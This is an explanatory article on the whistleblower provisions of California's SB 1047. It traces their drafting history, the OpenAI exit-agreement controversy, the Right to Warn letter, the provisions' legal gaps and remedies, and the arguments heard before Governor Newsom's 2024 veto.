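# The whistleblower protections in California's SB 1047 and Governor Newsom's 2024 veto

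## Why the bill included protections for AI workers

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the public argument concerned safety testing, legal liability and open-source software. Section 22607 of the bill would have protected people at AI companies who reported dangers or violations to the state. In September 2025, Newsom signed a later Wiener bill, SB 53, which also included whistleblower protections.

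The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of an early version of the bill. Encode Justice is a nonprofit that recruits young people to campaign against harms from AI. The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

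### The duties on developers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also come under the rules by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence, so the bill was aimed at models that had not yet been built.

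The aim was to prevent "critical harm", a term with four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
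- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.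 Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

Almost all of this depended on the developer reporting on itself. The company would write the protocol, choose the tests, judge the results and decide whether an event counted as an incident. An auditor would come once a year. If managers hid a bad test result between audits, the state would probably learn of it only from someone who worked there. Jesse Broad-Cavanagh argues in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (2024), an article from the law firm Katz Banks Kumin, that when conduct is illegal, dangerous to the public and easy to hide, the public gains by empowering the people in a position to know about it. Congress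 acted on that reasoning as early as the Civil War, passing the False Claims Act when defence contractors were cutting gunpowder with sawdust.

### Where existing law stopped

California already had a general whistleblower law, Labor Code Section 1102.5. The version in force from January 2024, which appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, bars employers from making or enforcing any policy that stops employees from reporting suspected violations to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee may be mistaken, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a breach of a local, state or federal rule.

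The law also forbids retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. According to *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office for employers to post at work, this protection covers workers who refuse to take part in something illegal and workers whom the employer only suspects of having reported. An employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the worker, make up lost wages and pay civil penalties.

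All of these protections depend on a suspected breach of law, except that a worker may also report unsafe conditions or practices "in the employee's employment or place of employment". This exception helps a technician who breathes toxic fumes in a laboratory, but not someone who thinks the laboratory's product will endanger people outside the building, which was the kind of danger that worried AI safety researchers. Few laws in 2024 specified how a developer should test a large model or when to hold one back.

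Suppose two engineers work at the same AI company. One discovers that executives lied to investors about the results of safety tests. That is fraud, so Section 1102.5 protects her if she reports it to the Attorney General. The other runs the tests and finds that the new model gives workable instructions for crippling a power grid. His managers read the results and release the model anyway. His finding is more alarming, but unless the release violates a statute, Section 1102.5 does not stop the company from firing him for reporting it.

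Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, alleged that Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval. He described this as a breach of internal safety protocols, which are not statutes. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Kokotajlo said he believed SB 1047 would have either prevented the episode or led an employee to report it promptly.

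He had a point about how the bill would work, because it required developers to follow their safety and security protocols as written. Violating a company's own protocol would therefore have been illegal, and even the old Section 1102.5 would have protected a report of the violation. But his example fits the bill less well than he suggested. The Assembly committee estimated that no model had reached the 10^26 threshold by mid-2024, so the duty to follow a protocol would not have applied to the model in India in 2022.

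Other laws did little to fill the gap. As Broad-Cavanagh explains, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects whistleblowers at publicly traded companies and certain subsidiaries, so it did not cover staff at a private firm such as OpenAI. Even at a public company, the report has to concern fraud or a similar offence. An engineer could use the act if the company had misled investors about how safe its model was, but not just because the model was dangerous. California courts also allow workers to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but they usually have to point to a statute that prohibits what the employer did. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that whistleblower protections go "hand in hand with other rules". Without such rules, it is hard for workers to know which reports the law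 will protect.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The limits of Section 1102.5 were an obscure point of employment law until the spring of 2024, when the public learned of OpenAI's terms for departing employees. Kokotajlo resigned that April and refused to sign the company's departure agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth. The equity was vested, meaning he had already earned it. News outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

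On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reposted on his blog. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Companies commonly ask departing staff to keep trade secrets, but this agreement also covered criticism based on public information. In Piper's reading, quoted by the Whistleblowers Blog, a former employee might have broken the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor.

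Vox followed up on 22 May with leaked documents. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) reported that the language had been standard since 2019, that some people had seven days to sign, and that OpenAI warned one person who asked for more time that not signing "could impact your equity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then said publicly that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". The leaked papers included April 2023 incorporation documents, signed by Altman, for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. They gave that company wide power to claw back former employees' stakes, but his signature does not settle whether he knew how staff were using that power.

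OpenAI retreated quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. The company promised to remove the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released most former staff from it, except where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements over the years, and five have said publicly that the company released them.

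OpenAI's retreat was voluntary. The legal publication Lawfare, quoted by AIWI, observed that the law had not changed, so any other AI company could still write terms like those OpenAI had proposed. In July 2024, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic confirmed that Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, which the company had been removing since 1 June.

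The exit agreements also most restricted the speech that Section 1102.5 left unprotected. An employer could not lawfully use a contract to stop an employee from reporting a suspected crime to the state, but this protection did not cover warnings about dangerous conduct that was lawful. California's Silenced No More Act already let workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a secrecy agreement, but no equivalent law covered the risks of AI.

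### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, Kokotajlo among them, and six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. (The Assembly committee's analysis dates the letter 2 June and credits it to OpenAI staff alone; both details are wrong.)

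The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the limits and risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. While no effective government oversight exists, they wrote, insiders past and present are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". Confidentiality agreements stood in the way. So did the law, because ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories "are not yet regulated". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

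1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
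4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request was the boldest because it covered confidential material. But the signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public.

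OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", TIME reported. She also pointed to a hotline, open since that spring, where employees could raise concerns anonymously. But Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, told CNN that outsiders could hardly judge how seriously the company took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure to move fast.

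The letter asked companies for promises and did not mention SB 1047 or any other bill. Its concerns were also broader than Wiener's, ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over AI systems, and only the last of these comes close to the bill's idea of critical harm. But the letter also complained about whistleblower law, which only lawmakers could fix.

The bill included whistleblower protections before the letter and the scandal over OpenAI's contracts became public. The version of 20 March 2024, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed before those events, barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the Attorney General that the company was out of compliance. Like Section 1102.5, that clause required the worker to suspect a breach of the law. The events of May and June gave legislators a reason to go further. When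 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June, its analysis opened with three paragraphs of the letter, and Wiener agreed to expand the protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said industry insiders had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She told The Markup that the state's protections "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI", because such systems might cause harms that nobody could yet predict.

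## How the protections in the final bill would have worked

Section 22607 of the enrolled bill, the text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, would have let workers tell the state about a dangerous AI model even if their employer had broken no law. It would also have required developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The drafters borrowed several definitions and remedies from older employment laws, and some of these fitted AI companies badly.

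### Who had duties and who had protection

Section 22607 would have applied to developers of covered models and to their contractors and subcontractors. If a developer had hired an outside firm to test a model, neither company could have punished the firm's staff for reporting to the state.

The bill defined "employee" by reference to a 1976 provision in the Labor Code's chapter on professional strikebreakers. The provision, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1132.4* (2023), covers anyone who "performs services for wages or salary" under a contract of employment. The person's job did not matter, so an accountant who came across a damaging email would have had the same protection as the researcher who ran the safety tests. The bill also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm from covered models.

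Covering contractors mattered because AI companies often hire outsiders for safety work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the later law, gives the examples of safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Section 1102.5 protects only employees, so an independent tester cannot rely on it. But SB 1047 took its definition of a contractor from a law that bars dishonest builders from public construction projects. That law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a contractor as a "firm, corporation, partnership, or association" and the managers responsible for it. This may not include a freelancer who tests models alone. A court could have read the definition broadly, because the bill called for "liberal construction", meaning that judges should interpret it to serve its purposes.

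San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists board members among the people SB 1047 would have protected. But the bill's definition of "employee" includes officers and not directors, although another part of Section 22607 mentions both. A director who held no other role at the company would have had a weak claim to protection.

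The bill also might not have protected people who reported after leaving a company. The borrowed definition is in the present tense, and nothing in Section 22607 extends it to former employees. A worker fired for making a report would have had a claim, since she was an employee when she made it, but someone who resigned before reporting might not have. The Markup wrote that the bill would protect employees like Kokotajlo, which was true of him while he worked at OpenAI but doubtful once he had resigned.

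OpenAI's exit agreements put pressure on employees just as they left, and Section 22607 did not mention equity. Section 22606 might have helped them, because it would have voided contract terms that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden" the enforcement of liability for violations. A promise never to tell the Attorney General about a skipped safety test arguably burdens that enforcement.

### Reports to the state

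A worker could have reported two kinds of information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The first was evidence that the developer had breached Section 22603, which contained the bill's safety duties. The second was evidence that an AI model created an unreasonable danger of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. In both cases, the worker would have needed "reasonable cause to believe" that the information indicated such a breach or danger, the same standard as in Section 1102.5.

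The operative text of the bill expressly includes reports about models that are not covered models. Staff at a company that had trained one covered model could therefore also have reported on its smaller models, or on a model that belonged to someone else. The official digest at the front of the bill mentions only covered models when it summarises the whistleblower rules, and Broad-Cavanagh uses the same narrower wording.

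For covered models, the two grounds would have overlapped heavily. Section 22603 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an engineer who reported such a release would usually have been reporting a violation too. The second ground would have mattered more for models below the thresholds and for covered models still in training, where a developer could take reasonable care and still produce a dangerous model. Under it, an engineer who knew that a model could help crash a power grid could have reported the danger without knowing which provision the company had breached.

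The harm would have had to be enormous. A chatbot that gave one person fatal medical advice, for example, would have fallen far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. San Francisco Public Press describes the reportable subject too broadly, as "any risk of serious harm".

Developers could not have blocked these reports through terms of employment, or by trying to enforce such terms. A company that used an engineer's confidentiality agreement to threaten her out of going to the Attorney General would have broken the law even if it never sued her. The general law, Section 1102.5, does not apply to employers' rules that protect trade secrets, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). Section 22607 had no such exception, which favoured workers because an AI company could try to call almost any test result or training detail a trade secret.

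In other respects, the bill's ban on retaliation was narrower than the general ban in section 1102.5, which also protects whistleblowers' relatives and people whom the employer suspects of planning to report. Section 22607 banned retaliation only "for disclosing information". If a company fired an engineer because it expected him to call the Attorney General, he would have had to argue that the dismissal was an unlawful way of preventing the call.

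The same list also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the safety and security protocol, but only if they already violated California's competition law or another state law. The prohibition therefore added little except a way for the Attorney General to pursue such statements under the bill.

Under the bill, either official could publish a complaint or give it to the governor if they decided this would serve the public interest. Before publishing it, they had to remove confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The clause did not mention the worker's name, so anonymity would have depended on whether other laws treated the name as confidential.

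The power to publish would have been most useful for dangers that broke no law. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation of the bill. But if a small model was dangerous and legal, the Attorney General might have had nothing to sue over, and publicity could have been the state's main way to pressure the company. The section did not require either official to investigate a complaint or reply to the worker.

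### The anonymous internal channel

Every developer would also have had to provide a "reasonable internal process" for workers to report problems to the company anonymously. Workers would have needed only to believe in good faith that something was wrong, so they could have used this process before they knew enough to go to the state.

Workers could have reported a breach of Section 22603 or of any other law, including laws against fraud and discrimination. They could also have reported misleading statements about the safety and security protocol, even if those statements broke no law. They could have reported that the developer had "failed to disclose known risks to employees", which could mean either risks that the company hid from its staff or risks to the staff themselves.

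The list of concerns covered by the company's anonymous channel was mostly broader than the list for reports to the state, but it left out dangers that the company had not concealed and had not broken any law to create. An engineer could report such a danger to the Attorney General but had no express right to raise it through the anonymous channel.

The developer then had to do three things with each report:

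- update the person who made it at least once a month on the investigation and on any action taken, which for anonymous reports would have required a way to message someone whose name the company did not know;
- share the report and the response, at least once a quarter, with officers and directors whose conduct was not at issue;
- keep the records for at least seven years.

Under the quarterly rule, reports of problems would have reached company leaders without depending on the managers with the most reason to hide them. If a report accused the chief technology officer, for example, the rest of the leadership would still have seen it.

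Contractors' and subcontractors' staff who worked on covered models could also have used the channel. If anyone accused a contractor of misconduct, the developer would have had to brief the contractor's officers and directors who were not involved every quarter.

Developers would also have had to tell staff working on covered models about their rights. A company could have met this duty by keeping a notice on display in every workplace and giving the same information to new and remote employees, or by sending everyone a written notice at least once a year and making sure they all acknowledged it.

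### Remedies and penalties

Section 22607 would have given employees harmed by a violation one remedy they could seek themselves. They could have asked a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a dispute continues. The procedure came from Labor Code Sections 1102.61 and 1102.62. Section 1102.62, as set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025), requires a court to grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must also consider the chilling effect on other employees. The employer cannot suspend the order by appealing, but it may still discipline the worker for unrelated conduct.

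These rules date from 2017. Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017), a law firm's briefing for employers, explains that workers previously had to show they would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. That is difficult when the harm is a lost salary, because a court can order the employer to pay it later.

Section 22606 would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for a breach of the whistleblower rules, but only if the breach "would constitute a violation of the Labor Code". Section 1102.5(f) of that code caps the penalty at $10,000 per employee for each violation, an amount LawAI calls "meagre" in its analysis of SB 53. By contrast, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train a model for a developer's first violation that injured someone or imminently threatened public safety. If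 that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, a thousand times the maximum for punishing one whistleblower.

The fixed penalty would have applied only to violations of the Labor Code, so on a plain reading it would not have covered the bill's most novel protection, which was for employees who reported dangers that broke no law. Firing such an employee would have violated only Section 22607, which was to go in the Business and Professions Code. The penalty would have covered firing someone for reporting a suspected crime, because that violates Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

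SB 1047 itself would have let only the Attorney General, not workers, sue for damages, and it did not specify whether the worker would receive any of the money. An earlier version would have let the Labor Commissioner sue as well, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Penalties the Attorney General collected would have gone to a state enforcement fund, whereas Section 1102.5 awards its penalty to the worker.

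But Section 22607 would have left other laws intact, and breaching the bill's safety duties would have violated a state statute, so a worker fired for reporting a breach could have sued under Section 1102.5. The Labor Code preserves an injured employee's right to damages in such cases (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1105*, 2023). Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law, adds that workers who win can recover their attorney's fees. The guide also notes the California Supreme Court's 2022 ruling that Section 1102.6 governs how courts weigh the evidence. Under that section, once the worker shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

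An employee who reported a danger that broke no law could not have used any of this. She might have sued for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, citing Section 22607 as the law the company had broken, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide whether that claim would succeed.

### An example: the skipped safety test

Suppose SB 1047 is in force and a company has spent $200 million training a covered model. Its safety and security protocol requires a two-week test of whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. The launch is running late, so a vice president cancels the test and releases the model. Ana, an engineer on the testing team, notices that the results folder is empty.

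The company has already broken the law, because Section 22603 required it to follow its protocol as written. It also has 30 days from the release to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement must describe how the signer checked that the company had complied, so an honest signer would have to account for the missing test.

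Ana first uses the anonymous channel, for which her good-faith belief is enough. Within a month the company must tell her what it has done, and within the quarter it must show her report to officers and directors who had no part in the decision. In its first two updates, the company tells her that the matter is under review.

She then writes to the Attorney General and attaches the test schedule and the message cancelling the test. These give her reasonable cause to believe that the company has breached Section 22603. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous, and she would still be protected if another team had run the test without her knowledge. The Attorney General can demand the full protocol, compare it with her documents and sue the company.

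Three weeks later the company works out who complained and dismisses Ana, citing poor performance. She sues under Section 1102.5, which applies because she reported a suspected breach of a statute, and asks the court for an injunction. The judge does not have to settle the whole case first, only decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The timing of the dismissal and a record of good reviews would help her. The judge must also consider that her dismissal might discourage her old teammates from reporting the next skipped test. If the judge agrees with her, the court can order the company to take her back while the lawsuit continues. If she wins, she can recover damages, a penalty of up to $10,000 and her attorney's fees.

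Ana's position would be weaker if the company had run every required test and her report concerned a smaller model that was dangerous but legal. Section 22607 would still forbid the company to fire her, but she would have no claim under Section 1102.5, which would put even her injunction in doubt. The bill borrowed its injunction procedure from Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.61* (2025), which applies to cases "brought pursuant to Section 1102.5". Her lawyers would argue that SB 1047 adopted the procedure without that condition, since otherwise it would have offered her a remedy she could never use. SB 53 later avoided the problem by tying its injunction rule to its own whistleblower section, as the text on FindLaw shows.

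### Gaps in the final wording

Under Section 22607, only two state offices could have received a protected report. A worker who went to a journalist would have had no protection under that section or Section 1102.5. A worker who went to a federal agency could have relied on Section 1102.5, but only if she suspected a violation of law. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, but neither section would have protected an engineer who warned the institute about a danger that broke no law. The same was true of a warning to the Board of Frontier Models, a state body SB 1047 would have created.

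Neither law clearly protected an employee who told an independent auditor about a skipped test, even though the auditor's job was to find out whether the company had complied. The employee would not have been speaking to the government, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.

Reports made only inside the company had a similar weakness, because the section banned retaliation only for disclosures to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner. The drafters seem to have thought it protected internal reports too. The clause on notices described the internal process as one for "protected disclosures", and another clause promised contractors' staff the same "protections against retaliation" as the developer's employees, but nothing in the section created those protections.

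Employees would have had to rely on Section 1102.5, which has a stricter standard of belief and covers only reports of breaches of law. It would not have protected people who used the channel in good faith but on weak evidence, or people who reported an undisclosed risk that broke no law. The company could have fired them if it worked out who they were. LawAI finds the same mismatch between good faith and reasonable cause in SB 53.

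Section 22607 would not have covered companies that had never trained a covered model, or their staff. Engineers at such a start-up would have had no protection under the section for reporting their employer's dangerous model to the state, although a large developer's employee would have been protected for reporting the same model. Very few companies would have had duties under the bill at first. By LawAI's count, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations as of 26 January 2026.

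Subdivision (b), the clause on injunctions, also contained a drafting error. It offered help to an employee harmed by "a violation of this subdivision", but the bans are in subdivision (a), and subdivision (b) contains no rule that a company could violate. Read literally, the clause would never have helped anyone. A court would almost certainly have corrected the error, but it would have had to decide whether the drafters meant subdivision (a) or the whole section. Under the first reading, workers could have sought injunctions mainly over gag terms and retaliation. Under the second, they could also have sought one over a company's failure to set up an internal channel.

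The definition of critical harm caused a more serious problem. It covered only harm that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or materially enabled. Read literally, this meant that a model that was not covered could hardly ever pose a risk of critical harm, so the express protection for reports about such models would have applied to almost nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect, and the call for liberal construction also supported a broader reading. A worker would probably have won that argument, but perhaps only after losing her job and going to court.

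## How the provisions changed and who argued for and against them

The conflict over models that were not covered probably arose because legislators wrote the bill in stages. By June 2024, the definition of critical harm required a covered model. Legislators later added protection for people who reported on other models, through work with a different committee, and nobody changed the definition to match. Between March and August, the whistleblower rules grew from a short clause about violations into a section with seven subdivisions. They drew almost no discussion at the Assembly hearings, where industry witnesses instead attacked the bill's liability and shutdown rules.

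### From a short clause to Section 22607

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February, and legislators amended it ten times before it passed, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The whistleblower clause was much the same in June as in March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the 20 March text in nearly the same words as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did three months later. The clause protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General, required developers to tell staff who worked on covered models about their rights, and let the Attorney General publish a complaint if this served the public interest.

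The whistleblower clause protected only reports of violations, so it became more useful in June, when the Assembly committee created more ways to violate the bill. The earlier version would have let a developer exempt a model from most of the rules by determining that it had no hazardous capabilities. Staff who worked on an exempt model would have had little to report, except that the company had claimed the exemption wrongly. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety and security protocol and assess the risks.

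The committee also rewrote a rule that required developers to "refrain from" releasing a dangerous model. Its staff worried that a company could comply just by trying not to release one. The new wording prohibited such releases outright, which would have made it easier for an employee to show reasonable cause to believe that a release was illegal.

Changes to the bill's audit requirements also affected how much the state would have relied on insiders. In March, the bill required outside audits only "as appropriate", so an employee's report might have been the only independent check on a company's claims. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, objected that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The June version required audits from 2028, and the final version required them from 2026.

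Amendments also narrowed the group of employers that the whistleblower rules would bind. The March text applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models likely to perform about as well. By June, the bill had dropped the second group and required that a model also cost more than $100 million to train. By late August, companies that fine-tuned a covered model came under the rules only if they spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

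The biggest changes to the whistleblower rules came after the June hearing. Wiener had promised to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand them. On 2 July he told the committee that he accepted its whistleblower amendments, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). A new version of the bill followed on 3 July, and most of the additions probably date from then, although legislators amended the bill twice more in August. The section had reached its final form by 22 August.

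| | March and June | 22 August and final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who could receive a report | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| Who had to obey the ban on retaliation | Developers | Developers and their contractors and subcontractors |
| What a worker could report | A developer's failure to comply with the bill | The same, plus an unreasonable risk of critical harm that broke no law |
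| Which models a report about danger could concern | No separate protection for reports of danger | Any AI model, whether covered or not |
| What a worker could ask a court for | Nothing in the committees' summaries | A temporary or preliminary injunction |
| Anonymous internal channel | None in the committees' summaries | Required, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

The most important addition was protection for employees who reported dangers even when no law had been broken. Without it, the bill would have added little to Section 1102.5 beyond new safety duties whose violation employees could report. The addition also addressed the complaint about whistleblower law in the Right to Warn letter.

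The final text also gave employees the right to seek an injunction themselves. Under the spring text, the Attorney General could seek damages only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. That would have done little for an engineer who lost her job because she reported a problem before it became an emergency.

Legislators also cut the Labor Commissioner's power to sue companies. That power does not appear in the March or June summaries or in the final text, so they probably added it in the July amendments and removed it in August.

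The final bill also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office. Under the June version, companies would have sent compliance certificates and incident reports to this office, while whistleblowers would have reported to the Attorney General. Under the final version, both would have reported to the Attorney General, whose staff could have compared what a company said about its tests with what its engineers said.

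Another cut slightly weakened insiders' position. On 2 July Wiener was still defending a rule that made it perjury to lie in a compliance certificate. The final text required only a signed "statement of compliance" and did not mention perjury. An employee who knew that an executive had signed a false statement could still have reported a breach of the bill, but the bill no longer specifically made signing it a crime.

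### Wiener and Bauer-Kahan

Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee on 18 June that the whistleblower protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add them. The versions of the bill largely reconcile the two accounts. The first amended text, dated 20 March, already protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. The Assembly committee did not hear the bill until almost three months later, so Bauer-Kahan cannot have added that clause.

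She has a better claim to credit for expanding the protections. Her committee's analysis recorded Wiener's promise to strengthen them, and she also sat on the Judiciary Committee, which worked with him on the new wording. The bill had contained some protections from early on, but the changes after June were so large that someone who helped with them could fairly say she had helped to add protections.

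Wiener said very little in public about the whistleblower protections at this stage. In June he devoted two sentences to them and described the coming changes as "refinements", which understated amendments that would let workers report dangers their employers had created legally. In July he mentioned them only in a list of amendments he was accepting. None of the bill's co-authors, Senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern, spoke about the protections at either Assembly hearing.

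Many of Wiener's arguments for the rest of the bill also support protecting insiders. The large AI companies had promised governments that they would test their models for severe risks, most recently at a summit in Seoul that May. Wiener argued that the state could not rely on these promises, because nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or how much pressure they would face to make money. Even if a law made the promises binding, someone would still have to notice when a company broke them.

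Wiener tried to reassure companies that feared lawsuits by telling the Judiciary Committee that the Attorney General lacked the capacity to sue everyone and would act only in the most extreme cases. This suggests that many whistleblowers' reports would have led to no legal action. He went further and said that the state could sue only after a catastrophe. That was too narrow even in June, when the bill also allowed lawsuits over an imminent risk to public safety.

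He had also refused to let private individuals sue under the bill, which may explain why the final text gave workers no right to damages. It allowed them to sue only for injunctions.

### The employees who supported the bill

The sponsors' witnesses said no more about whistleblowers than Wiener did. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, came closest at the July hearing, when he cited the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI as a reason not to leave safety to the companies. He did not discuss what the law should do for researchers who stayed and wanted to report a problem.

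In August, after OpenAI opposed the bill, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter, published a letter criticising the company's position. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging Newsom to sign the bill. They argued mainly that powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could reasonably test for those risks.

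The September statement is good evidence that support for the bill extended beyond a few people who had fallen out with one employer. It is weaker evidence of support for Section 22607, because someone could support mandatory safety tests without having a view on whether the Labor Commissioner should receive complaints.

Kokotajlo made the most specific claim about what the bill would have changed. He said it would have prevented or exposed the alleged release of an OpenAI model in India in 2022. But the model was too small for the bill to require its developer to follow a safety and security protocol, and the later, broader whistleblower protections would not have applied either. They covered reports about smaller models but bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, and no such developer existed in 2022.

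Even if OpenAI had been a developer under the bill, an employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee's analysis called it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, which OpenAI released publicly in March 2023, could cause harm on that scale. A test with a few thousand users might have been reckless without risking critical harm.

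The example is much stronger if the model is a covered model. Suppose a developer's protocol requires a safety board to approve every release, and a commercial partner releases the model to the public before the board has met. An employee of the developer could report this as a breach of the protocol, but Section 22607 would protect the partner's own staff only if the partner was itself a developer of a covered model or counted as the developer's contractor or subcontractor.

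### What the opponents objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce led the business opposition. In June its witness, Ronak Daylami, criticised the threshold for covered models, the penalties, the shutdown requirement and the power of the proposed Frontier Model Division. She argued that developers would be liable when other people misused their models. In July her colleague Laura Bennett compared the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody would use the engine in a dangerous car. Wiener replied that the bill required reasonable precautions, not a guarantee, and that carmakers also have to design their products with safety in mind.

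Neither witness mentioned whistleblowers, and neither did any other opponent who testified at the two hearings. One of those opponents, a weather-forecasting entrepreneur, feared that the rules would hold back the large models that small companies build on. The Assembly privacy committee quoted written objections from the Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, but these also concerned other parts of the bill, not the whistleblower protections.

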